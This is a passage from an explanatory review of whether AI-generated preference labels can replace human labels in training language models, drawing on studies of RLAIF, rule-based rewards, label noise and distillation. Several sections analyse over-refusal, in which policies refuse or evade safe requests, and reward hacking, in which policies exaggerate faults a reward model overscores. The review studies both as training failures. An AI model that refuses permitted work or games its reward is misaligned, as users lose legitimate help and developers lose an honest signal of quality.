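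More direct evidence about judgement is mixed. Bai and colleagues tested how well language models could pick the better response in 438 pairs that researchers had already labelled. About half the pairs were new and deliberately difficult, including some where an evasive reply was the worse choice. Models of up to 52 billion parameters approached the accuracy of a reward model trained on human labels, especially when they reasoned step by step. The researchers expected larger models to be competitive with it. On this test, then, the policies trained with AI feedback did not appear to have had a better judge than those trained with human feedback.

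Kundu and colleagues later found a stronger result. They trained a 175-billion-parameter reward model on 97,706 AI comparisons made under the good-for-humanity principles, with no human labels. On 500 pairs where four crowdworkers had independently agreed which response was more harmful, it matched their choice more often than a reward model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. This is evidence that the AI-trained model was more accurate in clear-cut cases, but the human-trained model may have carried over the faults of the old instructions.

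### What the Google study's harmless rates measure

Changed instructions of this kind do not explain the Google result. Lee and colleagues had raters judge each response alone, so evasive answers were not compared with more thoughtful ones. If Anthropic's old labels taught the human-feedback policy to evade, that should have raised its harmless rate, yet its rate was lower than the AI-feedback policy's.

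The AI-feedback policy may have been better at recognising harm, or it may have refused more often. Inconsistent human labels could also have made the human-feedback policy worse. Lee and colleagues report no helpfulness score for these two policies, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Extra refusals are a serious possibility. Both policies learned only from harmlessness comparisons, so nothing in the reward encouraged helpfulness. Bai and colleagues (April 2022) found that reward models trained mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful response. The policy that Kundu and colleagues trained without helpfulness data became evasive under AI labels too.

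The Google labelling prompt also pushed somewhat in this direction. In its first worked example, a user asks how to embezzle money. One response describes a method, and the other dodges the question and asks the user to explain more. The example correctly marks the method as more harmful, but it also presents a dodge as the safer option. The second example is more favourable to engaging with the user's question, because it treats a general explanation of ransomware as less harmful than advice on taking over someone's computer. Neither example includes a harmless request that the assistant should answer.

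Refusing more often could produce the observed gain, even if the refusals were random. Suppose the human-feedback policy, which was harmless 76% of the time, refused half of all requests at random. Half of its harmful responses would disappear, and its harmless rate would rise to 88%. A policy that refused only half of the requests it would otherwise answer harmfully would also score 88%, and users would much prefer it. Refusal is often the correct answer to a request for help with a crime, so the concern is whether the policy also refuses safe requests.

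Lee's team checked whether response length explained the difference. After they corrected for length, the rates were 91% for AI feedback and 78% for human feedback, so the gap was about as large as before. Length is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this result does not show whether the responses were useful.

### Counting refusals of safe requests

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) measured both unsafe answers and over-refusals, which are refusals of requests that a model should answer. Their method uses more detailed AI feedback than Constitutional AI does. Researchers write a policy on which requests the model should refuse and in what style. They then break the policy into simple statements about a response, such as that it contains a short apology, refuses the request, or criticises the user. A language model estimates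 the probability that each statement is true.

These probabilities feed into a score that the researchers add to that of an ordinary reward model, trained on human judgements of helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is usually the probability that statement $i$ is true, and $w_i$ is its weight. Suppose that, for a request the model should refuse, refusing has a weight of 1 and criticising the user has a weight of −0.5. A response with a 0.95 probability of refusing and a 0.90 probability of criticising the user would gain 0.95 − 0.45, or 0.50. A polite refusal would gain nearly twice as much. For a safe request the weights are different, and refusing lowers the score. The researchers fitted the real weights on synthetic responses of known quality, so that better responses would outscore worse ones by a margin. They labelled only 518 responses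 by hand and used them to refine the language model's prompts.

The human-feedback baseline was carefully built. Annotators who had worked on similar safety data for several months collected four responses to each prompt and rated them from 1 to 7, following detailed instructions. Researchers on the team then judged the trained models' responses, which were shown in random order with the models' names hidden. The researchers classified 283 of the test prompts as deserving an answer and 70 as deserving a refusal.

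| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

In Mu and colleagues' results, the policy trained with human feedback had a perfect harmless rate, higher than that of the policy trained with AI feedback. The tradeoff, shown in the second column, was that it refused about 15% of safe requests, compared with 3% for the AI-feedback policy.

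Mu and colleagues combined the two columns into an F1 score, a kind of average that falls sharply if either number is low. Rule-based rewards scored 97.1 and human feedback 91.7, but the policy with no specific safety training scored 95.8, also above human feedback. A developer who regards one dangerous answer as worse than several needless refusals would reject that ranking. On a smaller policy, the researchers also set heavier weights by hand. In their automated evaluation, this version was about as safe as the human-feedback baseline, with far fewer over-refusals. That suggests rule-based rewards offer more than a different trade-off between safety and over-refusal, though the evaluation used the same kind of AI judgements as the training.

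The human-feedback policy's caution came from an imbalance in its reward model's data. The first version of the policy refused every safe request in the evaluation. The researchers had told annotators to collect varied responses, but had not specified how often a safe prompt should include a refusal as a bad example, and only a third of safe prompts did. Across the safety data, refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as bad ones, though the annotators may have judged each response sensibly. Safety comparisons made up just 1% of the reward model's data, but the imbalance was enough to make refusals score almost as well as helpful answers. The researchers then added a poorly rated refusal to the data for every safe prompt and retrained the model. The 84.7% in the table comes from this corrected version.

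Rule-based rewards avoid that problem by scoring the policy's own responses during reinforcement learning. If the policy refuses a safe request, it is penalised at once, even if no dataset includes a similar refusal. OpenAI's experiment therefore changed how feedback was turned into reward as well as where the feedback came from. The supervised examples differed too, because one policy's ideal responses came from annotators and the other's were synthetic. The experiment favours a system of detailed rules applied by AI over one particular human-labelled dataset, but it doesn't isolate the quality of the labels.

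Developers can also combine AI and human feedback. When Mu and colleagues added their rules to the reward model trained on human safety labels, the resulting policy's refusal rate on safe requests fell by about 16 percentage points, but its safety score also fell by about three points.

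## How good the human labels and their reward models were

If the human labels in the Google study were made carelessly, or if the reward model learned little from them, then the equal ratings show only that AI feedback can match weak human feedback. In two cases, from harmlessness experiments at Anthropic and OpenAI, training on human labels led a policy to behave in ways the developers did not want. Google's team used some of the same Anthropic data, so the quality of its human labels and reward model deserves a close look.

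### More accurate reward models, no better policies

Lee and colleagues tested each reward model on held-out human preferences, measuring how often it gave the higher score to the response the annotator had picked. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Task | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels | How raters judged the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 79.3% | 74.2% | RLAIF won 50% against RLHF |
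| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | RLAIF won 52% against RLHF |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | Harmless rate of 88% for RLAIF, 76% for RLHF |

The reward models trained on human labels predicted human choices better than those trained on AI labels on all three tasks. Puzzlingly, this advantage disappeared when people judged the resulting policies. It was largest on helpfulness, at 8.2 points, yet raters split almost evenly between the two policies. On harmlessness, the policy trained with the less accurate, AI-labelled reward model had the higher harmless rate.

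Part of the answer is that the held-out preferences came from the same pool of annotators, under the same instructions, as the human training labels. Lee's team called the gap natural for this reason. In 1,000 held-out pairs of summaries, the human-trained reward model would match the annotator on about 51 more pairs than the AI-trained one. If PaLM 2 L had missed real differences in quality in those pairs, the human labels should have led to a better policy. But the annotators' choices may have reflected their own taste, such as a liking for a particular tone. The human-trained reward model would then score higher for predicting a taste that new raters might not share.

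Careless slips by annotators cannot explain the puzzle in this way. Suppose that a share $e$ of the held-out labels are wrong at random, and that a reward model prefers the truly better response in a share $a$ of pairs. It matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

For two reward models, the measured gap is therefore the true gap multiplied by $1-2e$. If a fifth of the test labels were wrong, a measured gap of 5.1 points would mean a true gap of 8.5. Random errors in the test labels make the human-trained model's lead look smaller than it is, which makes the tie between the policies harder to explain. Only errors or tastes shared by the training and test labels can inflate the lead.

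The HH data show some sign of such shared tastes. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites an average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. If two people each pick the better response with probability $p$ and err independently, they agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so 63% agreement implies that $p$ is about 0.755. A reward model that always recognised the better response would then match a worker's pick about 75.5% of the time. The human-trained model for helpfulness reached 76.0%, so either it made no mistakes or it had also learned habits that the workers shared. This calculation is crude, because the researchers may have applied different standards from the workers, and Anthropic had dropped the weakest preferences from the data, which should raise the 75.5% limit somewhat.

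### Annotators and raters were different people

The people who supplied the human labels did not judge the finished policies, and the two groups had different tasks. OpenAI's contractors had followed detailed written criteria, while Google's raters ranked summaries by quality. Anthropic's workers had judged replies in their own conversations, so they knew what they wanted from the assistant, whereas Google's raters read other people's. For harmlessness, the workers had compared two replies and the raters judged each one alone. (Anthropic's own comparison had a similar mismatch, because the company changed its instructions between training and evaluation.)

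Both policies were therefore judged by the preferences of a third group, the new raters. An AI labeller that agrees less often with the original annotators may agree just as often with the new raters. The criteria in PaLM 2 L's summarisation prompt may even have been close to the ones raters use to rank summaries by quality. Scoring both reward models against the raters' own rankings would test this directly, but Lee and colleagues do not report doing so.

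Whether the mismatch makes the test unfair depends on who will use the model. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that when users need to agree with a model's decisions, developers should train and evaluate it on data that represent those users' preferences. If a developer recruits annotators from its own users, human labels would give it an advantage that the Google design could not reveal. The developer would not have this advantage if it bought labels from whichever workers were available.

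The raters also disagreed among themselves. Three raters judged each example, and their agreement, measured by Kendall's W (which runs from 0 to 1), was between 0.6 and 0.7. That corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.40 to 0.55 between pairs of raters. Any random part of this disagreement pulled the head-to-head win rate towards 50%.

### What accuracy leaves out

Held-out accuracy measures how often the reward model scores the preferred response higher, but not by how much, even though the policy learns from the scores. The test pairs also came from older models, so accuracy on them is weak evidence of how well the reward model will score what the policy writes late in training. A reward model can rank four out of five ordinary pairs correctly and still score responses with one kind of fault too highly, and the policy can then learn to produce that fault to raise its score, which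 is called reward hacking.

In the Google study, for example, the more accurate of two reward models produced the policy that raters liked less. Lee's team trained two summarisation policies that differed only in the prompt used to obtain the AI labels. One prompt simply asked which summary was better, while the other defined the criteria and asked for an explanation first. The reward model trained on labels from the simple prompt had an accuracy of 77.9%, against 74.2% for the other. Yet raters preferred the policy from the detailed prompt in 59% of direct comparisons, or 55% after correction for length.

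Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model on labels from a much smaller AI labeller. Its accuracy was only 66.4%, nearly eight points below that of the main RLAIF reward model. Yet its policy beat the SFT model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the main RLAIF policy, and the difference was not statistically significant. If accuracy generally has so small an effect on win rate, the human-trained models' lead of five to eight points in accuracy could easily disappear in the final ratings. Lee and colleagues concluded that accuracy is related to a reward model's usefulness but may not reflect it well. Three policies are too few to establish how loose that relationship is, but a loose relationship is the explanation with the most direct evidence.

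The form of the labels may matter too. When Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on only the clearest tenth of the HH comparisons, it quickly fitted them almost perfectly by learning superficial patterns. Replacing the all-or-nothing labels with softer ones greatly improved its performance. This makes it more plausible that, in the Google study, soft labels gave AI feedback an advantage unrelated to PaLM 2 L's judgement.

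### How much noise the human labels contain

None of this shows whether better human labels would have produced a stronger opponent for AI feedback. Wang and colleagues looked for bad labels in the HH dataset by training ten reward models on the same comparisons in different random orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, which means the models scored the rejected response higher on average even after training on the opposite label.

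Many other pairs had an average gap close to zero. In one, with an average gap of 0.0027, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One reply is "What kind of running are you interested in?" and the other is "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" A worker had to choose one, and a reward model trained on that choice learns a distinction that hardly exists.

Wang's team then trained separate reward models on each tenth of the data, ordered by average gap. Models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than chance on validation data, and those trained on the next two did about as well as chance. Reversing the labels in the lowest two tenths made that data useful. The team also had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs, and it agreed with the human label in 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest positive gaps but only 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest gaps.

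These results make it likely that many HH labels are wrong or arbitrary, but the figure of a quarter is not an error rate, because a worker with an unusual but sincere preference would look the same as a careless one. GPT-4's support is also hard to rely on here, because the dispute is over whether AI judgements can replace human ones.

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) measured how such errors affect the trained model. The researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label pairs of responses from a 770-million-parameter SFT model, corrupted a chosen share of the labels, and then trained the smaller model on them with DPO. They did this for both TL;DR summaries and helpful dialogue.

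When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, each ten-point increase in the error rate lowered the win rate over the SFT model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly with 45% of labels wrong, and only completely random labels made the policy worse than the SFT model.

If both kinds of label in the Google study were in the flatter range, the policies could perform almost equally well even though one set of labels was somewhat noisier. Cleaner human labels would then bring a modest gain, but enough to break a tie. The experiment is a limited guide here because the reward model that defined the truth also judged the results, and because none of the three kinds of noise favoured a particular style of writing. A labeller that consistently prefers longer answers will teach the policy to write longer answers, however many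 labels it supplies.

Gao and colleagues also list error rates for AI labels, including 22% on TL;DR. That figure is the share of pairs on which PaLM 2 L disagreed with OpenAI's annotators, so it counts every disagreement as the AI's mistake. Lee's team compared PaLM 2 L's 78% agreement with the annotators against the 73–77% agreement among people on the same dataset. This comparison is too generous to the AI, because they measured the 78% only on pairs where the annotator was highly confident, which are presumably easier.

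### Evidence from newer work on inconsistent labels

Since 2024, researchers have tested more directly whether filtered or corrected labels train better models. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports that, on the HH dataset, a reward model trained only on pairs classed as robust led to a better policy than one trained on all pairs.

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained small language models, of 125 million and 500 million parameters, on 30% of the human labels and had them label the other 70%. They then trained larger models on either these new labels or the original human labels for the same pairs, so only the labels differed. The small models' labels gave better results on the harmless part of the HH dataset and on the harmless and helpful parts combined, but not on the helpful part alone. Training on only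 the 30% of labels in which the small models were most confident gave better results than the full human set on every part.

The small models learned the task from human labels, so a plausible explanation is that they reproduced the workers' common preferences without the individual mistakes. This supports the suspicion that the HH labels can be outperformed. It is weaker evidence than a human evaluation would be, because another reward model scored the results, and that model may itself favour whatever preferences most annotators share. Each result also came from a single training run.

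The problem extends beyond HH. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. Their method jointly estimates the true preference for each pair and the reliability of each annotator, giving more weight to annotators whose answers agree with the estimated preferences. The 227 annotators in MultiPref had an average reliability of 0.646, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing among "first", "second" and "tie" would give about 0.33. The method classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple averaging. In HelpSteer2 the share rose from 12% to 32%, although the researchers had no annotator identities and used each annotation's position instead.

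Policies trained with these reliability estimates generally did better on automatic benchmarks, but often only slightly. The finding that many apparent preferences may be ties is more useful for the Google comparison. Unlike forced choices, soft labels can record ties.

### A human evaluation of propagated labels

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (August 2026) reported a small test with human judges on HH. They trained a probe (a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations) on 500 human-labelled pairs, then used it to label up to 50,000 more. One policy learned from the probe's labels and another from the 50,000 original labels.

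Four annotators compared the policies' responses, and under DPO they clearly preferred the policies trained on the original labels. The Llama 3.2 3B policy trained on the probe's labels won 21% of comparisons and lost 65%, and the result for Gemma 3 4B was similar. Under IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between the two responses instead of widening it indefinitely, the Llama policy trained on the probe's labels won 76% and lost 19%.

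The sample was small. Galatolo and Beloucif describe 250 response pairs in total, spread over six comparisons, although a table caption gives 250 for each. The percentages fit about 42 pairs per comparison, since 76.2% is 32 wins out of 42 but doesn't match any whole number of wins out of 250. With 42 pairs, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way.

Something besides label quality seems to have affected the IPO result. The probe-labelled policy beat a policy trained on random labels only 53% of the time, with 21% ties, so it did better against the policy trained on the original labels than against the one trained on random labels. The paper's AI judge, using 500 prompts, disagreed with the human judges and gave the probe-labelled policy 34% wins and 45% losses against the original-label policy. IPO may have made poor use of the original labels in this run. Even so, the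 ranking of label sources reversed between the two algorithms, which suggests that a ranking found under one training method may not hold under another, and Lee's team tested only one.

The probe learned from 500 human choices, and the language model was never asked to choose between responses, so the probe's labels are not an AI labeller's judgements. When Galatolo and Beloucif asked models of up to 14 billion parameters to choose between HH responses, the models matched the human labels about half the time, no better than guessing, while the probe matched them 57% to 62% of the time. The experiment therefore concerns how useful a few human labels can be, and it does not count as evidence in favour of RLAIF.

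### Would fresh human labels have won?

A critic can argue that the Google study compared a carefully prompted AI with old human labels, some of them from workers who had only loose instructions. Kraus and Kroll recommend clear instructions, practice rounds with feedback, and short tasks to prevent fatigue, which should all reduce careless errors. Labels from new annotators working under those conditions might well produce a better policy than PaLM 2 L's labels.

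Better procedures do not guarantee good labels. In OpenAI's experiment with rule-based rewards, training on data from experienced annotators still made the policy refuse too often. Stricter rules can also raise agreement between annotators without capturing what people care about. Kraus and Kroll describe a study of television violence whose coding scheme achieved high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime drama.

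Defenders of the Google design usually argue that fixed public pairs isolate the labeller, whereas a fresh round of annotation would normally change the prompts and responses too. This is a reason to keep the pairs but not the old labels. Researchers could give new annotators the same pairs and the AI labeller's instructions, and let them record degrees of preference. This would isolate the labeller better than the original experiment did, because the instructions and the form of the labels would match as well.

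Until someone runs the missing experiment, the objection is stronger for dialogue than for summarisation, because OpenAI's closely supervised annotators agreed with one another more often than Anthropic's workers agreed with its researchers. On summaries, AI feedback therefore tied with reasonably good human labels, whereas the tie on helpfulness may be partly due to poor ones. The experiment need not be expensive. If 5,000 pairs of summaries are enough, as Lee's early results with AI labels suggest, three new human judgements on each would cost about $10,000 at the team's estimated price.

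## How the choice of AI labeller and starting model changes the result

In the Google study, the policies were extra-small versions of PaLM 2 and the AI labeller was the large version. Training a smaller model on a larger one's output is called distillation. The small model usually learns by copying the large one's answers, but preference labels can also pass on ability. Lee and colleagues note that training a reward model on AI labels can be viewed as a form of distillation.

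Raters liked the policies trained on AI and human labels equally, and that result stands even if distillation explains the gains. But distillation does affect who can rely on the result. A developer with access to a much better model might gain as much by training the policy to copy that model's example responses, while a developer training its own best model has no better model to use as a labeller. Both need to know how much of the gain over the SFT model came from the strength of the labeller and how much from the weakness of the SFT model.

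### A strong critic after a weak teacher

In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noted that open models that had improved with AI feedback had often been fine-tuned on answers from GPT-3.5, then trained on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. They call the model that writes example answers the teacher and the one that labels preferences the critic. When the critic is stronger than the teacher, an improvement could come from the comparisons themselves or from the introduction of a stronger model.

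To separate the two, the researchers took about 46,000 single-turn instructions, with GPT-3.5's answers, from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They had GPT-4 and Claude answer the same instructions. They then trained several open models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families, either by supervised fine-tuning on all the prompts or by a two-stage RLAIF method. The first stage used 10% of the prompts for fine-tuning, and the second used the other 90% for DPO, with GPT-4 or Claude as the critic. They chose this split because Llama 7B had improved quickly on the first tenth of the examples and very little on the rest.

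Each preference pair contained one answer from the teacher and one from the fine-tuned model. Pairs more often contain two of the model's own answers, but the researchers used mixed pairs because these gave better policies and the researchers wanted to show RLAIF at its best.

The evaluation used AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares a policy's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The critic also acted as the judge, using the same prompt. This carries its own risks, but it should favour policies trained on that critic's preferences.

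| Example answers from | Preferences from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (all prompts) | None | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5 (10%) | GPT-4 (90%) | More than 10 points above the baseline for most models |
| GPT-4 (all prompts) | None | As good as GPT-3.5 examples with GPT-4 feedback, or better |
| GPT-4 (10%) | GPT-4 (90%) | Little or no better than GPT-4 examples alone |

The results followed the same pattern with Claude in place of GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the improvement from AI feedback was almost entirely due to the gap between the teacher, which wrote the training examples, and the critic, which gave the preferences. When the same model did both, training on its preferences added little.

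### Why copying can beat feedback

This is a surprising result, because the policies trained on preferences had practised for exactly the test that the judge set. To explain it, Sharma and colleagues simulated a simple bandit problem, in which a policy chooses one of 100 actions and receives a reward. A strong teacher usually picks actions around the 80th percentile of reward, and a weak student picks actions around the 40th. One policy copies 500,000 of the teacher's actions. The other learns from 500,000 pairs of the student's own actions, labelled by their true reward. The researchers fitted a reward model $r_\phi$ to those labels and calculated the best policy directly:

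$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_s(a)\, e^{r_\phi(a)/\beta}, \qquad \beta = 0.1$$

Here $\pi_s(a)$ is the probability that the student originally chose action $a$. Feedback multiplies that probability, so an action that the student almost never takes stays rare unless its reward is far higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, an action that starts out a million times less likely than another needs a reward 1.38 higher to become equally likely. The student's pairs also contain few of the best actions, so the reward model has little data for scoring them. In the simulation, feedback improved the student, but the policy that copied the teacher got a higher average reward.

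A lower $\beta$ would let the policy move further from the student, at the risk of reward hacking. The researchers expect feedback to do better where the student sometimes produces better answers than the teacher usually does, since the student could then learn to favour those answers.

The simulation fits the experiment with GPT-3.5 examples, where no pair contained an answer from GPT-4. It fits less well when GPT-4 was both teacher and critic. Every pair then included a GPT-4 answer, so the data contained good answers, but the feedback still added almost nothing. Perhaps GPT-4 mostly preferred its own answer to the student's, so the feedback repeated what the student had already learned from the examples.

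The starting model also matters. Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's feedback than the other models did. Sharma and colleagues tested whether its own poor answers were the cause by swapping the preference data of Llama 7B and Mistral 7B and measuring the win rates again.

| Model trained | Pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
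| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the model moved the win rate by 23.5 points, while changing the data moved it by only 2.6 points for either model. The smaller difference could be chance, since each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Part of the larger difference arose because Mistral started out stronger, but better data did not help Llama much, so the researchers suspected that some models are less able to learn from feedback. Comparing human and AI labels on such a model would probably show little difference, because neither kind of label would change it much.

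No policy in these experiments was trained on human labels, so the experiments cannot show whether AI labels match human ones. Sharma and colleagues also warn against concluding that fine-tuning could replace RLHF, because people find it much easier to compare answers than to write good ones. For a language model, writing an answer may be no harder than choosing between two, and choosing requires it to process more text.

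### When the labeller is no stronger than the policy

In Lee and colleagues' summarisation experiments, most of the gain over the SFT model did not depend on using a labeller larger than the policy. The policy trained with PaLM 2 XS, a labeller its own size, beat the SFT model 68% of the time, against 71% for the policy trained with the large labeller. That difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07), which is weak grounds for treating the two results as equal, but after correction for length both policies had a win rate of 59%. If AI feedback worked only by distillation, a labeller the same size as the policy should have achieved little.

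The labeller and the policy were different versions of PaLM 2 XS. The labeller was instruction-tuned, whereas the policy started from a version fine-tuned on Reddit posters' summaries, so the labeller could still have passed on something it had learned from instruction tuning.

The researchers went further with a method they call direct RLAIF, which needs neither preference pairs nor a reward model. Whenever the policy writes a response, an off-the-shelf language model rates it from 1 to 10. The score is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability $P(i \mid y, x)$ that the model assigns to each one:

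$$s(y\mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

If the model gives a probability of 0.2 to a rating of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the score is 7.1. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1 and used them as the reward.

The summarisation policy trained on direct scores from PaLM 2 XS beat the SFT model 74% of the time, or 65% after correction for length. It also won 60% of head-to-head comparisons with the policy trained on PaLM 2 XS's pairwise labels (56% after correction). Both policies learned from the same small model, so the improvement must have come from how its feedback was used. Lee's team suggest that a reward model captures the labeller's preferences imperfectly and goes out of date as the policy's writing changes. Direct scoring may also have helped because it rates one summary at a time, whereas PaLM 2 XS's choice between two summaries often depended on their order.

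On helpful dialogue, the model that rated responses was an identical copy of the one the policy started from. The trained policy beat that starting model 66% of the time, slightly more often than the main RLAIF and RLHF policies had (63% and 64%). The gain cannot have come from a stronger model, because the ratings came from the starting model. A model's responses vary in quality, so if it can recognise the better ones more often than not, it can learn to produce them more often without learning any new facts.

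This is the best evidence that AI feedback can be more than distillation, but raters did not compare these policies directly with the RLHF policies. The published length correction for direct RLAIF covers only summarisation, so longer answers may explain some of the 66%.

The Google study lacks the comparison that was decisive in the ShareGPT experiments, which here would mean fine-tuning PaLM 2 XS on summaries written by PaLM 2 L. The SFT model instead learned from summaries by Reddit posters. Raters preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to the posters' 79% of the time, so by that measure the posters' summaries were weak training examples. If fine-tuning on PaLM 2 L's summaries worked as well as either kind of preference training, human and AI labels would still perform equally well, but a developer with access to PaLM 2 L would have little reason to collect either kind of label.

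Copying would probably also cost less. At the GPT-4 prices that Lee's team used, labelling one pair cost about 5.7 cents. Writing one summary of up to 48 tokens would cost less than 2.8 cents, even with an equally long prompt, because the model would need to run only once.

### Agreement with people is a poor guide to the result

The finding that a small labeller did nearly as well as a large one is hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper. PaLM 2 L agreed with the human annotators on 78.0% of pairs, PaLM 2 S (small) on 73.8% and PaLM 2 XS on only 62.7%. Going from the largest to the smallest lowered agreement by 15.3 points and the win rate by perhaps three. Yet switching from the plain labelling prompt to the detailed one raised agreement by just 1.9 points, and raters preferred the resulting policy 59% of the time even though its reward model was less accurate.

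| Source of the labels | Agreement with annotators | Reward model accuracy | Win rate over SFT | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L, detailed prompt, main experiment | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 XS, detailed prompt | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 L, detailed prompt, prompt experiment | 78.0% | 74.2% | 67% | 63% |
| PaLM 2 L, plain prompt | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% | 59% |

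Some of the conflict comes from comparing different kinds of numbers. The 59% preference is a head-to-head result, while the three-point gap between large and small labellers comes from comparisons with the SFT model. Against the SFT model, the better prompt raised the win rate by four points. Raters never compared the large-labeller and small-labeller policies directly, but under the Bradley-Terry model, their win rates of 71% and 68% against the SFT model imply that the large-labeller policy would beat the other about 53.5% of the time. So the two changes had effects of roughly similar size, but it remains odd that a 1.9-point difference in agreement should matter as much as a 15.3-point difference.

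The type of error offers a partial explanation. When Lee's team swapped the order of the summaries, PaLM 2 XS chose the same position both times in 56% of pairs, nearly always the second, compared with 18% for PaLM 2 L. Suppose that on such pairs the averaged label matches the human choice only half the time. To reach 62.7% overall, PaLM 2 XS must then have matched it on about 79% of the remaining pairs:

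$$0.56 \times 0.50 + 0.44 \times 0.79 \approx 0.63$$

The same calculation for PaLM 2 L gives 84%. This estimate suggests that PaLM 2 XS gave far fewer useful labels than PaLM 2 L, but that the useful ones were nearly as good. It is probably a little generous to PaLM 2 XS. Averaging the two orders also moves the position-driven labels towards 0.5, which limits the harm they do. In a dataset of 92,000 pairs, about 40,000 clear labels would remain, and the team's early results had suggested that 5,000 could be almost enough. The reward model trained on PaLM 2 XS's labels was more accurate than the labels, as expected if many of the errors cancelled out.

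Errors in the same direction do not cancel out. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) showed this with a deliberately trivial preference. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote about six bold section headings per response. The researchers used DPO to train it to prefer responses with three headings to responses with two. It then wrote 81 per response, turning nearly every word into a heading. Preference training had taught the model to add headings, and it went far beyond the number in any example. Fine-tuning on the three-heading responses alone instead lowered the number to 4.4.

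The plain prompt may have given PaLM 2 L a slight bias of this kind, which rarely changed its choice between existing summaries but which the policy could exaggerate. That would explain why a more accurate reward model produced a worse policy, but Lee and colleagues report no evidence that identifies such a bias.

Chance could also explain the difference between the large and small labellers. Policies trained on labels from the same model and prompt beat the SFT model 71% of the time in one experiment and 67% in another, which is a bigger difference. The 59% preference was statistically significant, but the test accounts only for chance in which examples the raters saw, not for how differently the two policies might have turned out if the researchers had trained them again. Lee's team acknowledge that two policies are too few for firm conclusions.

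The choice of prompt deserves as much attention as the choice of model. On summarisation, PaLM 2 L's agreement ranged from 69.8% to 78.0% depending on the prompt, and a prompt with eight worked examples scored lowest. Using a bad prompt with the large model lowered agreement more than switching to PaLM 2 S did.

### Swapping the labeller in other experiments

The most direct test is to keep the responses fixed, change only the labeller and train a policy on each set of labels. *Tulu 3: Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2024), which describes the open model family Tülu 3, reports such a test with five AI judges. Each judge rated responses to the same 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and a policy was trained on each set of ratings with DPO.

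| Judge | Average benchmark score | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 56.9 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 18.6 |

The averages differ by only 0.7 points, but this may understate how much the choice of judge matters, because most of the benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics and coding, on which preference training often has a small effect. In a related *Tulu 3* experiment on UltraFeedback, the best DPO settings raised the average from 55.7 to 57.3. If the judge comparison started from a similar level, 0.7 points would be a large part of the total gain. The spread is wider on AlpacaEval, which is closer to a test of preference. All five judges were capable models, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with a weak one.

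Geng and colleagues paired answers from two small models, Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and always labelled the larger model's answer as better, without reading either answer. Training the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model on these pairs raised its average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. When GPT-4o labelled the same pairs, its labels matched the size rule 80.5% of the time, and the model trained on them scored 62.9. The two trained models performed similarly on most benchmarks, but not on AlpacaEval 2. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which cost about $10,000 to label with GPT-4o and included answers from much larger models, gave a score of 63.0.

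The size rule is often wrong about individual pairs, but it is right on average, which seems to have been enough. Geng and colleagues proved, in a simplified mathematical model, that training a student to prefer a weak teacher's labels to an even weaker teacher's can improve the student even if it is already better than both. The difference between the teachers points towards the right answer, and when a model has many parameters, their other errors are usually mostly unrelated to the student's own.

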